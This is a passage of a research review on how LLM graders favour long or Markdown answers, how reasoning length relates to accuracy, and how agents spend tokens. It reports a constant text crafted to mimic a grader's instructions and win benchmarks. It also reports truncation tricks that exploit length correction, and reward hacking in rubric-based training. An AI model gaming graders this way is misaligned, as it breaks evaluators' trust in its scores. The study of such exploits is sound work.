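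AlpacaEval's designers originally did not correct for answer length because the human verdicts they had analysed showed a similar preference for longer answers. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could raise their scores by making their models wordier. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured how easy this was by adding one sentence to the prompt, telling the model either to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, or to answer with as much detail as possible.

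| Model | Brief: raw win rate | Brief: length-controlled | Standard: raw win rate | Standard: length-controlled | Wordy: raw win rate | Wordy: length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

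GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. On the same measure, Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 were level when both used the standard prompt, but Claude 2.1 scored well above GPT-4 when it alone was prompted to be wordy.

The *length-controlled win rates* in the table come from a regression. For a tested model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, it predicts the log-odds that the grader prefers m's answer as

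(θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh[(length_m − length_b) / s] + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x

The first term is the difference in overall quality between the two models. The middle term is the contribution of length, where s is the standard deviation of the length differences and φ is the strength of the grader's preference for length when comparing this pair of models. The tanh function flattens, so an answer that is already much longer than the other gains little from further length. The last term allows for the difficulty of the instruction, γ_x, which may affect one model more than the other.

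After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, recompute the win probability for every instruction and average the results. This estimates what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. As an invented example, suppose two models are equally good, φ is 0.5 and one model's answers are always one standard deviation longer. The length term is then 0.5 × tanh(1), or about 0.38, which gives that model a raw win rate of 59%. Setting the term to zero brings the win rate to 50%.

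The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range to 41.9%–51.6%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which gave short answers, rose 20 places on the leaderboard. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the evidence that this was a real improvement was only moderate (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena is also an odd standard here, because its voters prefer long answers too. The result suggests that the model grader had overvalued length even more than people did, but it can't show that the corrected ranking reflects which answers were most useful.

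Some of the remaining movement in the table may be legitimate. A model that tries to be as brief as possible will sometimes leave out something the user needed, and a good grader should mark it down. The correction could also be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a model's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the model's losses to shortness and predicted that it would do well at full length, which raised its score from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% just by changing the requested length.

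### A constant answer that outscored real models

Another way to test a grader is to submit something worthless and see how it scores. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted a program that returned the same text for every question and would have had a win rate of zero with a human judge.

When the text only praised itself, for instance by claiming to be accurate and complete, it won less than 1% of the time on AlpacaEval, evidently because the GPT-4 Turbo grader detected that it didn't answer the question. The researchers then wrote a text that imitated the layout of the grader's instructions, so that the grader misidentified the answers it was comparing, and improved it by automated search. This version reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, against 57.5% for the best verified real model at the time. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto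 and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, two other benchmarks with model graders. The researchers did not use the benchmarks' questions to construct it.

The length correction made the error worse. Because the constant text was short, the regression adjusted its win rate upward, from 76.9% to 86.5%. The attack was deliberate and aimed at a 2023 model, so it is little evidence of how often today's graders overrate ordinary answers. A *constant-output baseline* is still an easy check to run on any benchmark, and evaluators apply the same idea to agents by running ones that do nothing.

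### Whether newer graders still favour length

The broadest recent measurement suggests that verbosity bias has almost disappeared. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model graders in March and April 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They correlated the difference in length between paired MT-Bench answers with the grader's verdict. The largest correlation was 0.0103, and 17 of the 21 graders were below 0.005. Norman and colleagues conclude that evaluators who use standard pairwise comparisons no longer need to prioritize verbosity bias. They caution that they used only one set of grading instructions and switched off the models' written reasoning.

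A controlled experiment on some of the same models gave a very different result. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) expanded each of 50 answers to about 2.8 times its length without adding substance, so the right verdict was always a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the grader preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. Soumik also tested pairs that differed only in formatting, Markdown against plain prose. Both studies included these five graders.

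| Grader | Correlation of length with verdict (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for the padded answer (Soumik) | Preference for Markdown (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, a bias score has a standard error of up to 0.14. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are therefore clearly biased toward padded answers, but Claude's slight bias toward shorter ones could be due to chance.

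The two studies are compatible if length mostly acts as a tie-breaker. Ordinary answers differ in correctness and relevance, and these differences may decide most verdicts. With padded pairs, the grader has only length to judge by. If so, verbosity bias matters most between systems of nearly equal quality, as those at the top of a leaderboard usually are.

The correlations between length and verdict also combine the grader's bias with any real relation between length and quality. Longer answers are sometimes more complete, so even an unbiased grader should show a small positive correlation. A value this close to zero could mean that neither effect was present in the MT-Bench pairs, or that the two cancelled out.

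Soumik separated them with a second set of 25 pairs, each with one complete answer and one cut off partway. All five graders chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of pairs. So they can detect missing content, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did so without favouring padding.

Four of the five graders preferred Markdown more strongly than padding. On 30 of the formatting pairs, every grader except GPT-4o chose the Markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with an average of 57% for two human annotators.

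*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses another way to separate bias from quality in existing data. It subtracts a grader's accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer is right from its accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is right. Suppose a grader scores 60% on the first kind and 90% on the second, a length bias of 30 points. Its overall accuracy is 84% on a test set where the longer answer is right in 80% of pairs, but 75% on a balanced set. The paper reports a similar drop for a related bias towards more informative answers. Graders were over 65% accurate when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, but little better than chance when it was wrong in half of them. A biased grader can therefore agree closely with human labels when the answers it favours are usually right in the test set.

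Results from other tasks vary widely. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that graders that read images as well as text were more vulnerable to wordier versions of the same answer than to changes in answer order. In *Play Favorites* (2025), model graders' ratings rose with length on every dimension. *MMReview* (2025) found that models reviewing research papers gave longer manuscripts higher scores, out of line with human reviewers' scores. By contrast, *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) found correlations of at most 0.15 between length and grade. GPT-5's answers in that study were two to four times as long as the smaller models' answers, but their length did not raise their scores.

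Evaluators should therefore test their own grader on their own task, and they should keep testing even if they find a low length correlation. Qwen 3 8B had one of the lowest length correlations in Norman and colleagues' study, at 0.0011, and gave almost identical verdicts when they repeated the test. Yet it chose the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders.

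### Long research reports

*DEER* (2025) found almost no correlation between word count and score in 800 reports by deep research agents, which search the web and write reports that can be as long as a book. A language model graded the reports, 16 on each of 50 tasks. Opposite biases on different tasks could cancel out in the pooled figure, so the study also computed a correlation for each task, and most of these were small too. With only 16 reports per task, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 before it is clearly distinguishable from chance. The study could therefore have missed a moderate bias on a single task, but a consistent preference for length across all 50 should have shown up.

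*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) sorted the errors of model graders on such reports into types. Length and tidy structure accounted for 7.7% of the errors. In another 7.7%, the grader overlooked or tolerated missing or made-up references, often because precise-looking numbers had misled it. A much larger share, 63.5%, came from judging the report on features unrelated to the main criteria, so correcting for length alone would leave most of the errors in place.

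The expert verdicts used to check these graders are also uncertain. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) includes 200 Chinese reports of about 2,000 to 158,000 tokens. Three experts scored them for comprehensiveness, insight, readability and instruction following, and their agreement was 68.44%. When experts differ this much, a small length bias in a model grader is hard to tell from ordinary disagreement.

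Graders can avoid this problem by scoring padding directly. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) gives each report separate scores for quality, factuality and redundancy, and compares paragraphs in pairs to find repetition. Its developers adjusted the grader's instructions until its scores for 120 reports came close to the average scores of three experts. This method does not penalise a long report that avoids repetition, whereas a correction based on word count would.

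### Medical answers and the value of length

In medicine, omissions in a short answer are easier to see. Graders often use a *rubric*, a list of specific points that earn or lose marks, such as naming the right drug or warning about a symptom. A longer answer can legitimately score higher on a rubric because it has room for more of the points. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that answer length correlated strongly with success on items requiring something to be present, but had essentially no relation to success on items requiring something to be absent.

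HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's benchmark of medical answers, compensates for the advantage of longer answers by deducting marks for length. According to *MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system tested on it, the deduction is 0.0000294 per character beyond 2,000, where full marks are 1. A 5,000-character answer loses about 0.09.

Among MDIA's own 525 test answers, those under 2,000 characters scored worst, averaging 0.47, because they left out points on the rubric. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71. Beyond 5,000 characters, the deduction outweighed the gain from the extra text. The questions behind the short answers may have differed from the others, so these averages don't prove that lengthening an answer would help, but they are evidence against treating brevity as a sign of quality.

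MDIA's developers then tried to separate padding from content. They told the system to cut filler such as preambles and transitions, but never drug names, doses, time windows or warning signs. The average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters and the score improved. The smaller deduction for length would by itself raise the score by about 0.05.

Some adjustments also reward short answers. The website LLM Reference, citing OpenAI's system card, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 31.1 on the hard questions of the original HealthBench before adjustment and 33.1 after it, with an average answer of 1,751 characters. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) sets the neutral length for each level of open-ended question at the median length of ten models' ordinary answers, which was 1,151 characters for standardised cases. Longer answers lose marks and shorter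 ones gain them.

A median measures how much models usually write, which may be more or less than a doctor needs. If all ten models padded their answers, the neutral length would be too long, and if they all left out the same warning, an answer that included it could lose marks for the extra words. The benchmark partly limits the damage by giving any answer with a safety-critical error a score of zero, which the length adjustment cannot raise.

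## Reasoning length and correct answers

Models often do better when they write out their reasoning before answering, so an evaluator might treat the number of reasoning tokens as a sign of how well a model has reasoned. Studies have found correlations between token count and accuracy ranging from strongly positive to strongly negative. Much of the disagreement arises because some studies compare different models, some compare answers to different questions, and some compare repeated answers to the same question.

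### Different models on the same questions

*DOoM* (Kuleshov, Kompanets and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on mathematics and physics problems in Russian, from school exercises to olympiad level. The models' token totals over the whole benchmark ranged from about 136,000 to 2.2 million and correlated with overall score at +0.707. The researchers conclude that more extensive reasoning is a critical factor for success.

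The figures support a weaker claim. Twelve of the models, including GPT-5, o3 and QwQ 32B, are reasoning models, which reason at length before answering. They averaged 1.53 million tokens and a score of 0.61, while the other 14 models averaged 0.36 million tokens and 0.33. The correlation between tokens and score is only about 0.30 among the reasoning models and about 0.41 among the others. About 85% of the covariance comes from the gap between the two groups, which also differ in age and training. Among the reasoning models, Qwen3 8B used 1.58 million tokens and scored 0.417, while GPT-OSS 120B used 0.67 million and scored 0.675.

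When every model in the comparison reasons at length, the positive relation between reasoning length and accuracy can disappear. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) gave 21 kinds of logic puzzle to four such models. GPT-5 was the most accurate at every level of difficulty and used the fewest tokens. It averaged 54.3% accuracy with about 12,900 tokens per puzzle, while Kimi K2 averaged 43.8% with about 36,300.

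Comparing two versions of one model controls for some of the other differences between models. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 models on 14 elementary tasks such as adding, sorting and finding a median. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 78.92% with about 379 tokens per answer. Phi-4-reasoning, a version trained to reason at length, scored 72.23% with about 6,066. On one division problem, Phi-4 used 47 tokens, while Phi-4-reasoning used 1,456 and checked its result three times for no benefit.

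In the same study's smaller pair, by contrast, the reasoning model was more accurate. Phi-4-mini scored 54.55% with 292 tokens, and Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 70.16% with 3,172. Training a model to reason at length can therefore raise or lower its accuracy, even on arithmetic.

### Pooled answers from one model

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, looked at variation in length within each model. They tested eight model variants on four benchmarks, three of competition mathematics (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and one of graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond). Each model answered every question 25 times. The researchers sorted the answers by length into five equal bins, calculated the accuracy of each bin, and correlated accuracy with length across the bins.

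The mean correlation across the 32 combinations of model and benchmark was −0.594, and 29 of the 32 correlations were negative. The three positive correlations all came from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at the lowest of its three reasoning-effort settings.

| Benchmark | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 0.504 | −0.365 | −0.961 |
| AIME 2024 | −0.166 | −0.680 | −0.755 |
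| HMMT 2025 | 0.871 | −0.793 | −0.967 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.682 | −0.340 | −0.970 |

A plausible explanation is that many low-effort answers stop too soon, so longer ones are more often correct, while at high effort nearly every answer is long enough and the longest come from questions that are hard for the model. But the smaller GPT-OSS-20B does not fit this explanation, since its correlations at low effort were between −0.60 and −0.69 on all four benchmarks. An evaluator therefore could not assume that the sign found for one of these models holds for the other.

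The correlations also look stronger than the underlying relation because they are calculated from bin averages. Suppose the five bins, from shortest to longest, have accuracies of 84%, 82%, 80%, 78% and 76%. Length and accuracy then correlate at −1.00 across the bins, but bin number and correctness correlate at only −0.07 across the individual answers, each scored right or wrong. With only five points, r would also fall outside ±0.5 about 39% of the time even if length and accuracy were unrelated, although Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging over 30 random seeds.

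Pooling questions also confounds reasoning length with difficulty. The bins with longer reasoning contain more of the hard questions, so accuracy can fall from bin to bin even if length doesn't affect accuracy on any single question.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues generated 48 answers to each question and compared a majority vote among the shorter half with one among the longer half, so both votes were on the same question. For GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, the shorter half did better on all four benchmarks, by only 0.1 to 4.0 percentage points. Voting can hide differences between single answers, but gaps this small suggest that difficulty explains much of the pooled correlation. The gaps were larger for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, at 1.5 to 10.6 points.

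Comparing the average length of right and wrong answers has the same weakness. *BARREL* (2025) found that wrong answers to factual multiple-choice questions were longer than right ones in all five reasoning models it tested, by 136.5% for QwQ-32B. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) tested two small models on the MATH benchmark and found that wrong answers averaged over 6,000 tokens and right ones under 3,000. Its limit of about 8,000 tokens probably added to the difference, because an answer that reaches the limit is very long and likely to be marked wrong.

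Su and colleagues ranked ten answers to each question from shortest to longest, so that every rank contained the same questions. In three of four combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy rose over the first few ranks and then fell. In the fourth, the shortest answers were the most accurate.

### Repeated answers to one question

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, used *question fixed effects*, a standard statistical way to remove differences between questions. They generated 16 answers to each question. From each answer's length they subtracted the average length for that question, and from its correctness (1 or 0) they subtracted the average correctness. They then correlated the remaining differences across all questions. For answer i to question q, with length L and correctness S, this gives

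r = Σ(L_qi − L̄_q)(S_qi − S̄_q) / √[Σ(L_qi − L̄_q)² · Σ(S_qi − S̄_q)²]

where L̄_q and S̄_q are the averages for question q. An invented example with four answers to each of two questions shows what the subtraction does.

| Question | Length (thousand tokens) | Correct | Length minus average | Correctness minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 0 | −3 | −0.75 |
| Easy | 4 | 1 | −1 | +0.25 |
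| Easy | 6 | 1 | +1 | +0.25 |
| Easy | 8 | 1 | +3 | +0.25 |
| Hard | 12 | 0 | −3 | −0.25 |
| Hard | 14 | 0 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Hard | 16 | 0 | +1 | −0.25 |
| Hard | 18 | 1 | +3 | +0.75 |

The original lengths and correctness scores correlate at −0.18 because the hard question has longer answers and more failures. Their differences from each question's averages correlate at +0.77 because the shortest answer to the easy question failed and only the longest answer to the hard one succeeded.

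Feng and colleagues left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. Correctness does not vary on these questions, so they would add nothing to the numerator of r, but their variation in length would enlarge the denominator and move r closer to zero. The result therefore applies only to questions that the model solves sometimes but not always.

The study tested ten models on 300 competition mathematics problems and the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. For most models, shorter reasoning was associated with higher accuracy on both sets, so the negative relation does not come from question difficulty alone. It was most consistent on the harder mathematics problems. Results on the easier ones were mixed, and some DeepSeek models did better with longer reasoning. For nine of the ten models, the 16 answers were generated at four different temperatures, a setting that controls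 how random the output is. Higher temperatures would explain part of the correlation if they made answers both longer and less accurate.

### Failed branches

Feng and colleagues suspected that length was a proxy for time spent on approaches that the model later abandoned. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet convert each piece of reasoning into a diagram of steps and mark the abandoned ones. The *failed-step fraction* is the share of steps that were abandoned. A lower fraction was associated with higher accuracy for every model on both sets of questions, while length was not associated with accuracy as consistently.

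They then ran two tests that they describe as causal. In the first, they generated 64 answers to each question and picked the one with the lowest failed-step fraction. On AIME 2025 this beat a random pick by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points. Picking the shortest answer also helped most models, though not GPT-OSS-120B. The fraction is therefore useful for choosing answers, but so would be any measure that predicted success without causing it.

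The second test is better evidence of a cause. The researchers took 240 pieces of reasoning that had ended in a wrong answer and cut each off just after a failed branch. They had the model continue each one eight times with the failed branch left in and eight times with it deleted.

| Model | Branch | Correct with branch kept | Correct with branch deleted | Correct with branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
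| DeepSeek R1 | First | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | First | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the failed branch raised the success rate by about 8 to 14 points. Failed attempts left in the text evidently make later steps worse, even after the model has abandoned them. But every example had ended in failure, so the deleted branches were probably more harmful than average, and the benefit in ordinary use may be smaller.

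### Which questions are sensitive to length

The length of a model's reasoning may matter little on questions that are far too easy or too hard for it. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), He, Zhou and colleagues tested three small Qwen3 models on two mathematics benchmarks and grouped the questions by how often the model solved them. Accuracy stayed high at almost any length on questions solved more than 75% of the time, and stayed low on those solved 25% of the time or less. On the questions in between, accuracy peaked near or slightly below the average length of the correct answers and fell at shorter and longer lengths.

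Some of this pattern is arithmetical. If a model almost always or almost never solves a question, its accuracy has little room to vary with length. The researchers also measured how far each answer's length was from the average length of the correct answers to the same question. When only a few answers are correct, they automatically lie close to their own average, which can create or sharpen a peak. Su and colleagues, whose ranking doesn't have this problem, also found that moderately short answers often did best.

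Token use can rise sharply with difficulty, as it did on Berdoz and colleagues' puzzles. GPT-5's mean token use rose from about 4,200 on the easiest level to 19,900 on the hardest, while its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 5.7%. Kimi K2's mean token use rose from 10,600 to 61,300, and its accuracy fell from 77.1% to 1.0%.

Berdoz and colleagues also split the open models' reasoning into individual claims, such as which digit belongs in a cell, and checked them with the puzzle software. The share of correct claims tended to fall as token count rose (correlation −0.576). They conclude that token count, like other measures of size, mainly tracks puzzle difficulty. Longer reasoning also contained more checking relative to the steps that led to the solution (r = 0.53).

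### Tokens allowed and tokens used

The number of tokens a model is allowed differs from the number it uses, and accuracy can rise with one and fall with the other. These results therefore do not mean that a developer should impose a low token limit.

Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, describe an answer under a token limit as having one of three outcomes: correct, incorrect or unfinished. For a limit of B tokens,

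P(correct within B) = P(finished within B) × P(correct, given finished within B)

Qwen3-8B was asked for the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. One attempt gave the right answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. In another, the model got a remainder wrong while testing 97, rejected that number, and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. A third was still testing candidates when it reached the 4,096-token limit.

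Suppose a model attempts 100 questions with no limit. The figures are invented.

| Tokens used | Answers | Correct | Accuracy of these answers | Total correct with a limit at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,000 | 60 | 54 | 90% | 54 |
| 2,001–4,000 | 30 | 15 | 50% | 69 |
| 4,001–8,000 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 71 |

Accuracy drops from 90% to 20% as answers get longer, but raising the token limit from 2,000 to 8,000 adds 17 correct answers. If the limit only cuts the text off and the model does not know about it, a higher limit can never reduce the expected number of correct answers, because each run is the same up to the point where the lower limit would have stopped it.

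Experiments with real limits fit this account. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that raising a limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and made none worse. In another experiment, raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens improved none of 1,319 answers and made one worse. Average use rose by only 2.9 tokens, because nearly every answer had already finished within 1,024 tokens. A token limit is therefore a poor guide to how much a model wrote.

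Srivastava and colleagues limited Phi-4-reasoning, the wordy model that had done worse than Phi-4, to 1,024 tokens. The model had been using far more tokens than the task required, but its accuracy still fell from 72.23% to 53.48% under the limit.

Unlike a limit, an effort setting changes how the model reasons from the start. *MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 5,111 questions about molecular structure, with answers that software can check exactly. Moving from medium to high effort raised GPT-OSS 120B's score from 26.5% to 47.5% and GPT-OSS 20B's from 27.2% to 35.7%. Yet in each of the ten best model configurations, wrong answers were longer on average than right ones. Reducing effort from high to medium because long answers are often wrong would have lowered scores by up to 21 points.

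The gain from more reasoning effort depends on the task. On the basic arithmetic tasks from Srivastava and colleagues, o3 scored 97% at low, medium and high effort, but used about 8% more tokens at the higher settings.

Developers can also force a model to keep reasoning by adding a word such as "Wait" when it is about to stop. *Does Thinking More Always Help?* found that accuracy first rose with this extra reasoning and then fell, and attributed the fall to greater variation in the output. *When More Thinking Hurts*, by Zhou, Ling and colleagues, found that each additional token brought less benefit at higher budgets. It also associated extended reasoning with models abandoning correct answers.

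### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which more reasoning makes results worse, a pattern they call *inverse scaling*. In one task, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, then reads up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and must then say how many fruits it has. The correct answer is two, regardless of how many irrelevant statements are included.

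They compared reasoning lengths in two ways. In the controlled version, they requested different amounts of reasoning, from none to many thousands of tokens. In the natural version, they didn't request any particular length. They generated five answers to each question and compared the shortest answers with the second shortest, and so on. Both methods use the same questions at every length, but only the controlled version deliberately changes how much the model reasons. In the natural version, a model may write more because it is already confused.

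On the fruit questions, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% with long reasoning in both the controlled and natural versions. The controlled result is good evidence that asking for more reasoning lowered its accuracy. DeepSeek R1 dropped much further, from 70% to 30% with five distractors, but only in the natural version, so its longer answers may have been more a symptom of confusion than a cause of it.

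The two methods also gave different results on logic-grid puzzles, in which the model works out from clues which property belongs to which person. In the natural version, longer answers were less accurate for all nine models, with one or two possible exceptions. When the researchers requested more reasoning, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered, and most of o3's changes were within the margin of error.

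In a third task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Including a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, where accuracy stayed high as reasoning got longer. Their results therefore show that longer reasoning can cause errors, but give little evidence of how often it does so in ordinary work. The models they tested date from 2025, and newer ones may handle distractors better.

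### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen and colleagues propose replacing token count with a measure of how much computation goes into each token. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and after each layer researchers can extract a provisional prediction of the next token. The prediction often settles in an early layer for a common word such as "and", but it may keep changing until near the last layer for a number after an equals sign.

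To measure this, they compare each layer's prediction with the final one using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. A token's *settling depth* is the first layer at which the divergence falls to 0.5 or below. The token counts as a deep-thinking token if this layer lies at least 85% of the way through the stack, which in a 36-layer model means layer 31 or later. The *deep-thinking ratio* is then

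DTR = deep-thinking tokens / all tokens in the answer

Writing more text does not automatically raise the ratio, because it is a proportion. Across the same 32 combinations of model and benchmark, its mean correlation with accuracy was +0.687. On AIME 2025, the correlation between length and accuracy changed sign with GPT-OSS-120B's effort setting, but the ratio's correlation stayed between 0.796 and 0.930. Reversing the sign of token count gives a mean correlation of +0.594, but at low effort the reversed count would correlate negatively with accuracy on three of the four benchmarks.

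The ratio's correlation also had the wrong sign in two cases, both on AIME 2024. It was −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking and −0.192 for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort. Qwen3's correlations were above 0.8 on the other three benchmarks, so an evaluator could not have predicted its negative result from those similar tests.

These correlations use the same five pooled bins as the length correlations, so they too may be exaggerated and may partly reflect difficulty. The researchers also chose the cut-offs of 0.5 and 85% after comparing alternatives on one of the combinations they report.

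The voting experiment avoids the pooling problem. For GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort on AIME 2025, voting among the half of the answers with the highest ratios scored 94.7%, compared with 92.7% for all 48 answers and 87.3% for the shorter half. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the advantage over using every answer is less than one problem. But the researchers calculated the ratio from just the first 50 tokens of each answer and stopped generating the answers with lower ratios, which roughly halved the computation. Calculating the ratio requires access to a model's internal layers, so outside evaluators can generally do it only for models with open weights.

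## Tokens, steps and tool calls in agent logs

Most of an agent's token count is text that the model has already read. Each time the model makes a request, the software running the agent sends back the whole history of the run. Suppose every round adds 2,000 tokens to that history. After 50 rounds the history is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has read 2.55 million tokens (2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50)). After 100 rounds the history is twice as long, and the amount read has roughly quadrupled to 10.1 million. An agent's total therefore depends heavily on how many rounds it took and how much text its tools returned, and much less on how much it wrote.

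### Token use across models, tasks and runs

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 16,000 runs in all. The models included GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi-K2 and three versions of Claude Sonnet. All eight used the same agent software. Because every model repeated every task, they could compare token use across models, tasks and repeated runs of the same task.

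Among the eight models, those that used more tokens generally solved more tasks, but Kimi-K2 used the most tokens and solved the fewest tasks. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 did well with few tokens. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each averaged over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5.

These differences seem to be characteristic of the models. The models ranked similarly by token use on the 230 tasks that all eight solved and the 100 that all eight failed. They generally used more tokens on the tasks they failed, with an increase of under 0.5 million for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but about 2 million for Kimi-K2. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks. They also found a mostly positive relation between token use and accuracy across models, with a positive correlation on six of the benchmarks.

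Bai and colleagues found that the tasks that used the most tokens had the lowest success rates, whichever model attempted them. Difficulty probably explains much of this, although human ratings of difficulty correlated only weakly with token use (rank correlation 0.32). Of the tasks that experts expected to take a programmer under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

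To hold difficulty constant, the researchers ranked each model's four runs of a task by total tokens used. The highest-token run typically used about twice as many tokens as the lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Accuracy rose slightly from the lowest-token run to the second lowest, then levelled off. The paper's introduction describes a decline at the highest token counts, but its main results show a plateau, and the decline appears only in a supplementary analysis of output tokens. Within a task, then, total token count was nearly uninformative about success and not clearly anticorrelated with it.

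Agents viewed and edited the same files repeatedly far more often in the expensive runs. Bai and colleagues interpret this as inefficient searching, but note that not every expensive run fits that description. Repetition is also common in successful runs. On the tasks that every model solved, about half of the file actions by Kimi-K2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Coder were repeats.

Some of this repetition comes from the code the agent is working on. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, built six pairs of codebases that behave identically but differ in tidiness, measured by the number of problems a code analyser flags. Claude Code attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on each version. Its pass rate was the same on both, but on the tidier code it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt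 work for the company that makes the analyser. They dropped the 9.7% of runs furthest from the typical token use for their task, so the result is weak evidence about extreme runs.

### Work that continues after the tests pass

An agent can also keep using tokens after it has solved a problem. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026), five models solved 100 programming-contest problems in each of four languages. The agents could see every test and had a script to run them, and the prompt included the line "These are the only tests I care about." The researchers later re-ran every saved version of each agent's solution to find the first that passed all the tests. The table gives median output tokens for the Python problems.

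| Model | Tokens up to the first passing solution | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 1,820 | 3,628 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 1,756 | 294 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 878 | 104 |
| GLM-5.2 | 758 | 117 |
| GPT-5.5 | 606 | 42 |

An agent has to use some tokens after it finds a solution, because it must run the tests and print a message to submit its work. Gemma used far more than that. When it replaced one passing Python solution with another, more than half of the changes were cosmetic or attempts to speed up the program, which the task did not require.

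Gemma often had no evidence that it had finished. In 44 of its runs it wrote a passing solution without ever getting a passing test result, and in 43 of those it never ran the test script. On one problem it had a correct program by its second turn but kept revising it until it ran out of time. One of its last edits changed the recursion limit, although the program used no recursion. The run failed because Gemma had not submitted anything.

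The other four models did not show this behaviour, but their token counts still varied for reasons unrelated to success. On the same problem, the five models used 28% to 69% more output tokens in OCaml than in Python. Accuracy changed little, except that Gemma did much worse in OCaml.

### Reasoning effort in agents

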